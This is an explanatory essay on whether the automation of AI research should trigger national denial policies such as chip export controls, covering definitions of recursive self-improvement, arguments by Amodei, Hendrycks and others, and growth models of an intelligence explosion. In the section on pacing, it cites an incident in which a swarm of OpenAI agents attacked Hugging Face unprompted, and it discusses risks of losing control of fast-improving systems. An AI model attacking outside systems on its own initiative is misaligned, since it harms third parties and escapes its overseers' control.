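# AI research automation rates as a trigger for national AI denial strategy

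## What AI research automation is, and what a denial strategy is

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use each generation of their systems to help build the next, and hand over more of the work each time. This could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research yields more capable AI. Some strategists expect the loop to become so strong that the leading country will keep its lead. They therefore recommend denial, a state's policy of withholding advanced chips, models, cloud access or know-how from its rivals. A government that took this advice would have to decide when to act, so it would need a way to measure how strong the feedback loop has become.

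### The stages of AI research

Most AI research is experimental. Suppose a researcher suspects that adding worked proofs to a model's training data would make it reason better. The team designs a test, perhaps two small training runs that differ only in their data. They write the code, find time on a cluster of chips and keep the runs from crashing. Then they read the results and decide whether the effect is real and whether it justifies a much larger and more expensive run. To do research without people, AI would have to take over four stages: coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results.

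The companies divide this labour between two jobs, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. Automation started with the engineers' work, much as researchers had expected. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) rated engineering as easier to automate than generating ideas and predicted that coding would be automated first.

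By late 2026, AI has gone furthest in automating the running of experiments. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. Agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks with many steps. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes most of the code that the company's staff merge. AI also helps make training material. An employee of a leading company told the July 2025 workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error), far more than he could have built alone.

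The evidence on experiment design is patchier. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* described it as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When a task is well-defined, somebody has already chosen the question and probably decided what would count as an answer. A smaller case, A-Evolve-Training, shows AI designing its own tests more clearly. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* described it as a system for improving a language model of 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used each round's results to change its approach to the next. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly.

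AI systems also propose and test their own ideas in "some projects", according to AISI. Anthropic had Claude agents run one such project from start to finish, though people chose the problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard reported in *Recursive self-improvement explained* that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem over more than 800 cumulative hours. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long.

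In analysis, models already do routine grading on a massive scale, filtering training data and scoring solutions, which once needed human judgement. They are weaker when a result is ambiguous, which is common in research, and a wrong call can waste an expensive training run. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026, and according to Inc. Russia, their letter listed models' weakness with ambiguous results among the things that could slow progress, along with shortages of computing power and fresh training data.

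People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the October 2026 RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding doesn't cover undisclosed systems, and companies often use new models in their own work before releasing them. Companies' wording can also make research sound more automated than it is. When Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research and development, it meant that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising.

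Toner and colleagues arrange the same work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation, and strategy and leadership at the top. They warn that full automation requires automating the top rungs, and that data on those rungs may stay scarce until shortly before it arrives. This matters for any trigger, meaning a stated value of a measure at which a government would change policy, because the plentiful data comes from the bottom of the ladder.

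### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement roughly means AI systems building more capable successors. Authors disagree about how much of the building the AI must do. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a research note for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found three usages. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk count any feedback in which models help produce better models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic require a fully autonomous loop. AISI likewise connects the term with full automation, where no human intervention is needed.

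These differences would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to write the phrase into policy. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Mint that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Under the loosest definition, the condition for a trigger would therefore have been met before anyone proposed one. The strictest definition has not been met, and a government that waited for it might not act until most of the acceleration it was worried about had already happened. Some sceptics would require even more. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, told Live Science that a system does not qualify unless it can also enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. A group of researchers in China has proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with a five-level scale, which rises from development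 led largely by people to systems that improve the way they improve themselves.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give up the term for technical purposes and define two narrower ones:

- *R&D automatability*: AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people, because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.
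- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or the computing power for training.

Full automation of AI research and an intelligence explosion are easily confused, but either might occur without the other. The statistician I. J. Good conflated them in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Their definition of an explosion also holds human labour constant instead of removing it, so progress could in principle become self-sustaining while people were still doing part of the research.

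### Denial and diffusion

The United States has practised partial denial since October 2022, when its Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The government has since tightened and relaxed those rules for reasons ranging from trade bargaining to worry about Chinese military computing. None of the changes depended on a measurement of how automated AI research had become.

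Diffusion is the policy of spreading AI widely at home and selling it abroad. In July 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI as complete packages, from chips through models to applications. A state can pursue both diffusion and denial by selling to friends and withholding from rivals. The two policies conflict when the state must decide whether a particular buyer should get a particular chip.

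A state would favour denial if it believed that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes this expectation, treats the all-out race it drives as a serious risk to the United States, and proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. So a strategist can share the worry about AGI without favouring denial. The case for denial needs the further claim that the advantage will last, and automated research is the mechanism that would make it last.

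### The chain from automated research to a preserved lead

A denial trigger tied to research automation depends on five claims.

1. AI systems do a growing share of the tasks in AI research. Benchmarks test whether they can, and company records show how much work staff actually delegate.
2. Researchers produce more as a result. Studies of uplift measure this: how much faster people work, or how much more they produce, with AI than without it.
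3. AI progress speeds up. Trend data on model capabilities bears on this claim, as do estimates of how much less computing power developers need over time to reach a fixed level of performance.
4. The leader pulls away from its rivals. Comparing the best models of two countries shows the size of a gap, but leaves open what caused it and whether it will grow.
5. Denial would preserve the lead.

Each candidate measure covers one link in this chain, and a government has to infer the later links. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes a wider set of metrics, describes a similar problem with the existing data. The data consists mostly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice or what its broader consequences are.

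Much of the expert disagreement is about how far more output leads to faster progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why a large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller one overall. If coding and running experiments take up 60 per cent of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 46 per cent as long as before (the untouched 40 plus 6), so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if that part took no time at all, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. The progress multiplier, which is the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it, could be lower still, because making researchers faster does not give a company more chips for their experiments.

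Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants had quite different views of what would happen next. Some expected each round of automation to speed up the next, so that today's bottlenecks would soon disappear. Others thought research could become highly automated and still run into diminishing returns, or that the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest, as in the example above. In the "expanding pie" view, progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

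New data may not settle whether AI progress will accelerate, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. People who expect slow progress can say that the research tasks AI has newly taken on were the easiest to specify and check, and people who expect fast progress can blame a model's failures on the software tools around it. This is a serious problem for a trigger, because a government could set a threshold for delegated work, watch a company pass it, and find its advisers no closer to agreement.

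The automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, as the commentary *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argued in February 2026, and most of it will take place out of public view. Any threshold therefore marks a point in a gradual change, and whoever sets it has to explain why they chose that point and not one a few months earlier or later.

Acceleration means that AI progress is getting faster. A lead is self-reinforcing if being ahead causes it to widen. Acceleration alone does not make a lead self-reinforcing, because a follower whose research speeds up in the same way can stay the same number of months behind.

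The lead might be only in AI research, since a system could become very good at that and remain ordinary at weapons design or manufacturing. Some of the workshop participants thought it self-evident that skill at AI research would carry over to most other fields. Others expected developers to need costly data and slow trial and error in each new field, which would put a lag between automation inside a company and large effects outside it. A long lag would give both a rival and the government considering denial time to respond, and the government might be able to wait for better evidence.

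Measures of research automation are least useful for judging the last claim, that denial would preserve the lead. Denial's effect on the lead depends on how much rivals rely on the chips, models and know-how that the state can withhold, and how quickly they can find substitutes.

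## Strategic arguments for and against tying denial to automated research

The best-known arguments for denial call for governments to put controls in place early, without waiting for research automation to reach a set value. Other writers look at the same automation and recommend threats of sabotage, preparation at home or a deliberate slowdown. They disagree about how automated research would change the balance between states. A government following the debate also has to work out whose research to monitor.

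### A temporary lead that might last

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity pushed its engineers to get more out of each chip. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

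Developers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of any given ability, and Amodei guessed that the cost falls about fourfold each year. Developers spend the savings on smarter models, so their total spending still rises. He estimated that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that fitted the existing trend. He therefore saw no reason to think that cheaper training would make chips matter less. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would need millions of chips.

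American companies would have those chips. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought that if China had them too, it might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China did not have them, only the United States and its allies would have such models for a time. AI could by then help build smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that this leaves the world a choice between domination by American AI and by Chinese AI.

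Amodei called the durable advantage possible, but said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last. He would have a government watch China's supply of chips, because export controls have to work before powerful AI arrives. He accepted that some chips would get through, but thought that smugglers who can hide a billion dollars of trade would struggle to hide ten billion. He values the lead because of automated research, but does not tie the controls to any particular level of it.

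Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains the mechanism more fully. Companies discover better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a company with more chips finds more improvements. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models take over more of the research, until an advantage in computing power becomes a lasting lead in AI. It thought the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in the chip controls and acting against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. At publication in May 2026, it put the existing lead at several months or more.

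The argument is weakest at its last step, from more discoveries to a wider lead. More chips probably yield more discoveries, but a follower can often copy a discovery without repeating the experiments behind it. The gap grows only if the leader finds improvements faster than the follower can learn of them and use them. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the answer, since Chinese models compete with its own. This is a reason to want independent estimates of the lead, though it doesn't refute the argument.

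Theft would be the quickest way to copy a model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China and several other states could steal the first such models almost immediately. It also gave a possible reply, that a thief would still lack the computing power to run enough copies to compete. If so, chip controls would keep some value after a theft because they would limit how much the rival could do with the same model, but it would no longer be true that only one side has it.

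The value of a lead depends on what AI can do outside the laboratory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country with a three-year AI lead over a rival to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He argued that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and withholds them from adversaries, and he rejected treating AI mainly as a technology to sell around the world. In January 2026 he had likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea for the sake of Boeing's profits, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). That comparison assumes that AI's military importance outweighs its ordinary commercial uses. Much of the disagreement from supporters of diffusion is over that assumption.

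### The rival's response

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a rival builds vastly more powerful AI, a state's survival is at risk whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The paper locates the danger at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. It argues that a state should watch for a rival approaching that point and be ready to disable the rival's project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The standoff requires each side to recognise the danger point in the other's laboratories, which may be impossible from outside.

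Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to withhold dangerous AI capabilities, but mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their view of great powers is hard to reconcile with denial that aims at a commanding lead. In January 2025, Amodei saw a large and lasting American lead as a success, whereas they expect superpowers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI and think an all-out American project would typically lead to extreme escalation. A government that tightened chip controls while its own companies automated their research would give its rival a reason to attack soon.

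*Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares this kind of deterrence with racing. A state that threatens a rival's project may spend less than it would on an all-out race, with a lower chance of failure. Deterrence also slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. The paper counts deterrence among the promising strategies but gives military escalation as its first drawback. Escalation is also the drawback that planners seeking permanent superiority are most likely to leave out, since they tend to focus on managing the rival's chip supply and assume the rival will be passive.

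### Preparing under uncertainty

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, treats the strength of the feedback as an open question. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much that would speed up AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks. They recommended that the government specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to become dangerous, and give any company that crosses one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

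That trigger applies to American companies. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China, but as part of the preparation they say should start now. They want the lead because it provides leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks, so their case does not require a permanent lead.

They say they are uncertain whether pacing is worth its downsides, and they try to choose policies that would do little harm or be useful even if automated research never arrives. Better government expertise easily meets that standard, but lengthening the lead over China meets it less clearly. If automated research proves unimportant, the United States will have given up chip sales for less benefit than it expected. A longer lead may also alarm China more if automated research proves very important.

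Dean Ball, an American policy writer, also favours acting early. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* he forecast that each leading company's effective workforce, counting AI agents, would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. He thought automated research might speed up AI progress without changing its nature, in which case most people would not notice, or might change AI itself and the strategic situation around it. Ball did not claim to know which would happen, but he thought targeted policy action was justified either way.

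Ball takes the fact that companies are automating research at all as the signal. They were already doing so, which means a government that shares his view doesn't need a threshold before it starts preparing. His bystander analogy also gives governments a reason not to wait until released products look startlingly better, because a real acceleration might not look like much to outsiders. Neither point favours denial over other early measures, such as requiring companies to disclose more about their research.

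### Whether a research lead becomes national power

The arguments for denial assume that leading in AI research makes a state more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical reasons to doubt this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that in past industrial revolutions, countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and electricity, through many industries than by inventing them first or dominating the new industries they created. The countries that did well had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. On this account, a government should spend its effort on skills and adoption, and should judge its position by how widely its firms use AI more than by a few months' lead at the research frontier.

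The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change how they work, and that safety requirements slow it further where mistakes could do serious harm. Faster research would therefore not bring equally fast economic or military change. They also distrust policies that depend on keeping AI from those who might misuse it, and would rather build societies that can withstand misuse.

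Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly compares the two countries on computing power, models and applications. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead in models too. China was more likely to dominate applications because it was already better at most forms of advanced manufacturing. The post describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one or two years behind and tries to get them into robots, drones and factories sooner. It adds that the Chinese do not really believe in recursive self-improvement, and would worry far more about that lag if they did.

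The case for denial depends heavily on the belief that a research lead reinforces itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to turn a research advance into working weapons or factories, and the follower needs 12. If the follower reaches the same advance seven months after the leader, it finishes 19 months after the leader's advance, five months before the leader does. If automated research has stretched the gap to 24 months, the follower finishes a year after the leader. Defenders of denial therefore have to show either that the gap will grow or that the leader can deploy as quickly as its rival.

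Amodei replies that powerful AI would do much of the deploying itself. He describes such AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagines assigning ten million of those geniuses to drone manufacture and another ten million to weapons research. Ding's history concerns technologies that people had to learn to use, so it might be a poor guide to AI that can learn for itself. Anthropic likewise expects a state to field some new military capabilities within weeks of a model acquiring them.

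This reply is more convincing for cyber operations than for industry, because the strongest evidence for it comes from software. Anthropic reported that after it gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software companies can distribute fixes over the internet, but a drone factory needs machinery, materials and trained staff, so we can infer very little from the Firefox result about how fast anyone could build one. Anthropic also concedes that China could overcome a deficit in models if it adopted AI faster at home and sold cheap systems abroad.

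Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factors such as manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics might matter as much. One answer is that sufficiently powerful AI would outweigh the other factors, but he then asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it. This objection weakens the strongest claims about the value of a lead, because the more decisive the AI, the less safe it is to assume that its owner benefits. It does much less damage to a modest case for denial, in which AI is one important source of power among several.

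Of the items on his list, energy is the one to which supporters of denial have the best answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. This addresses who will train the best models, but not the claim that a country with better factories could get more out of slightly worse models.

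### The same signal as a reason to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Fully automated research was central to the debate that followed. In September, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He called this feedback recursive self-improvement, though it was not yet complete, and warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

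His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also kept denial measures, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* listed as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quoted his wish for a lead "as large as possible".

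Amodei links denial to slowing AI development through the size of the lead over China. Democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, he wrote, but if they slow by more, Chinese projects will overtake them. If the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps to its old pace, the lead runs out after 14 months. Denial makes the lead last longer and so allows a longer slowdown. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", while still supporting export controls.

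This justification for denial differs from the one Amodei gave in January 2025, when the hope was that AI would build better AI and so turn a brief lead into a lasting one. He now wanted laws to stop that process before it was complete, and wanted a lead so that the country could adopt them without falling behind. A country that uses its lead to slow down can't also extend it by automating research at full speed. Anyone who cites Amodei in favour of denial should say which argument they mean, because evidence of rapid automation supports letting it continue at home under the first argument and restraining it under the second.

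The budget argument also doesn't define when a lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make the United States comfortable with pacing, and none had a clear answer. The policies on offer suggested that larger was always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason to avoid any limit on speed. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, used the small US lead in much this way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

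Sacks's conclusion depends on China keeping its pace while the United States slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would also slow somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models, buy training materials that American companies paid to develop, and copy methods that have already worked. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured from public release. The Institute for Progress estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should have produced a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation let Chinese companies close about half of that lead. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer for material to learn from.

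The article concludes that restricting companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Its estimates rely on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps, so 13 months is a rough figure. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and it weakens the claim that each month of American slowdown shortens the lead over China by a month.

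### Own-side and rival-side signals

A measurement of research automation means something different to a government depending on whether it describes domestic companies or a rival's. Anthropic is an American company, so its report that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research is evidence of domestic progress for the United States and of a rival's progress for China. The writers above often move between these two kinds of evidence without saying so. Amodei's evidence of acceleration comes from American companies, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned with what a state should do about research in other countries.

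The combinations suggest different policies for the leading state:

| | Rival automates slowly | Rival automates rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| **Own companies automate slowly** | Automation gives no new reason to change policy | The rival may overtake; withhold what it still imports, and invest or negotiate |
| **Own companies automate rapidly** | The lead may already be growing; guard models against theft, and consider using the lead to slow down | Both sides face the risk of losing control; seek joint limits, and expect denial to raise tension |

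Signs of rapid research automation at a state's own AI companies are weak evidence that the state needs new chip controls. They show that those companies may be about to speed up, but not whether the rival is doing the same. Amodei's original argument depends on both rapid automation at home and a rival without the chips to match it. If the rival is already far behind and short of chips, the state's lead might widen under existing controls.

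Evidence that a rival is automating its research makes a stronger case for acting against that rival, but it may come late. A company that is rapidly automating its research already has the chips to do so. New export controls cannot remove those chips, but they can limit how many more agents and experiments the company runs. The leading state would also have to consider speeding up its own research or negotiating. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the Davos meeting where Amodei also spoke that a slowdown "would require some coordination", according to Observer.

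The two signals are also connected, because American automation can spread to China. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk identifies agentic coding as the area where Chinese companies appear to have drawn most on American models. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation. About 13 million of them came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on agentic coding. In September, an Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

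Rapid automation of AI research in American companies could be an early sign of automation in Chinese ones, perhaps several months later. In that case, the useful form of denial would be controlling access to American models, because restricting only chips would leave open the main channel through which automation spreads.

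## Growth models: when automation sustains itself and when it secures a lead

Economists have long modelled technologies that help to improve themselves, and several research groups have adapted those models to AI. How fast new ideas get harder to find mainly determines whether AI progress keeps speeding up once AI does the research. Whether the leader also pulls further ahead depends on how the follower's chips compare with the leader's and how much of the leader's work the follower can access.

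### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Most of the models start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. If A doubles, they need half as much. Let E stand for research effort, which at first means human researchers and later includes AI systems that do the same work. Then

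growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

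When only people do research, E does not rise with A, so growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. Cunningham and colleagues note this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Under full automation, AI can do everything a human researcher does. If the company's stock of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

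Suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes six months. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If λ is still 1 but β is 1.25, then r is 0.8 and they take about 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months.

Nobody can yet measure r for research that AI does alone, so the estimates come from years when people did the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published several in 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed the evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and found a substantial probability that r is above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide and included values on both sides of 1. The data on research effort are poor because counts of papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counts of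 one company's staff and chips leave out whatever it learned from outside.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up the same question in 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. Their simulations gave a similar chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year or less, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. These figures follow from the ranges they chose for the inputs, so they are closer to informed judgement than to measurement.

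Automation could still be dangerous if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8, but full automation makes research ten times faster on the day it arrives. The first doubling then takes 0.6 months instead of six, and each later one takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. Even with this slowdown, the company completes 13 doublings in about 27 months, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. A government whose trigger required proof that r exceeds 1 would miss this case.

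### Partial automation

While people still do part of the research, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up the whole project. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When 80 per cent of the work becomes ten times faster, the project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Making that 80 per cent a hundred times faster raises the project's speedup only to 4.8, and it can never exceed 5.

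This ceiling on the speed-up weakens the feedback in the growth model. Once AI is very fast at its own share of the work, better software (A) adds almost nothing to research effort (E). The feedback continues only if AI also takes over more of the work. Cutting the human share from 20 to 10 per cent raises the ceiling from 5 to 10, and cutting it to 2 per cent raises the ceiling to 50.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model on these two effects. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the research AI does per unit of computing power by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The tasks depend on one another, so fast progress on one cannot fully make up for slow progress on another. A government would therefore learn more from how fast the human-only share is shrinking than from further speedups on tasks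 AI already does. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could slow research even if the human-only share reached zero.

Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI is good at improving only one of them, even making that process free only halves the total cost. Some improvements also have low natural limits. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. During a spurt, progress would speed up as the self-sustaining model predicts and then stall, so early data might not be enough to tell the two apart.

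### Whether chips hold research back

An AI that could do every research task would still need chips to test its ideas. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised this objection at Epoch AI. If research needs both thinking and experiments, a huge increase in thinking soon leaves companies without enough computing power for the experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reduces the dispute to one number, σ, the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and intellectual labour. If σ is above 1, more thinking can replace scarce chips, for instance by choosing better experiments, and the condition for explosive growth remains r > 1. If σ is below 1, each input needs the other, and the supply of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers a company runs. Growth could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that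 each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. This makes the two inputs look like substitutes, with a σ of 2.58. But experiments on near-frontier models also got bigger as the models grew, so a company might need more computing power just to run the same number of them. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking cannot replace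 experiments at all.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't distort the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both. The more optimistic version also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

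A bottleneck might also allow a great deal of acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where chips and thinking are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could then speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30, but a year's progress would then take about 12 days. Epoch acknowledged in its post that the strength of the bottleneck was crucial and that nobody had a good estimate of it.

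The historical evidence partly supports both sides. The ratio of chips to researchers has changed enormously without stopping progress, which counts against a severe bottleneck. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. If that holds, a company could not make up for a shortage of chips by running only small experiments to find better algorithms.

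### The time each cycle takes

The growth formula treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a company designs, trains and tests a model before using it to develop the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that earlier growth models neglected it.

The simple formula predicts that whenever r exceeds 1, growth heads towards infinity in a finite time. That would require an infinite number of cycles in that time, so generation time would have to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. The fast cycles improve only a small part of the system and probably run out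 of gains if the rest stays the same.

A minimum cycle length would still allow very fast progress. Suppose each cycle doubles an AI system's ability, and companies shorten the cycle from a year to three months but no further. Ability would double each year at first and grow 16-fold each year once the cycle reached three months. Growth would speed up while the cycle was shrinking, then become a steady exponential. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would help a government judge both how strong an acceleration is and how far it could go.

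Ord also warns against reading too much into short runs of data. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but we could not tell from those figures where it would end. Whether growth explodes depends on the whole path, and strong returns at one stage can make up for weak returns at another. Near the borderline, small errors in measuring AI ability could change the forecast.

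Nathan Lambert calls the present process "lossy self-improvement". Models help to build better models, but friction reduces the gain from each cycle. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he expected AI to become reliable at many tasks that it had rarely managed before, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. In the growth model, such losses mean that research effort rises less when AI improves. This makes acceleration less likely, though strong enough feedback could outweigh the losses.

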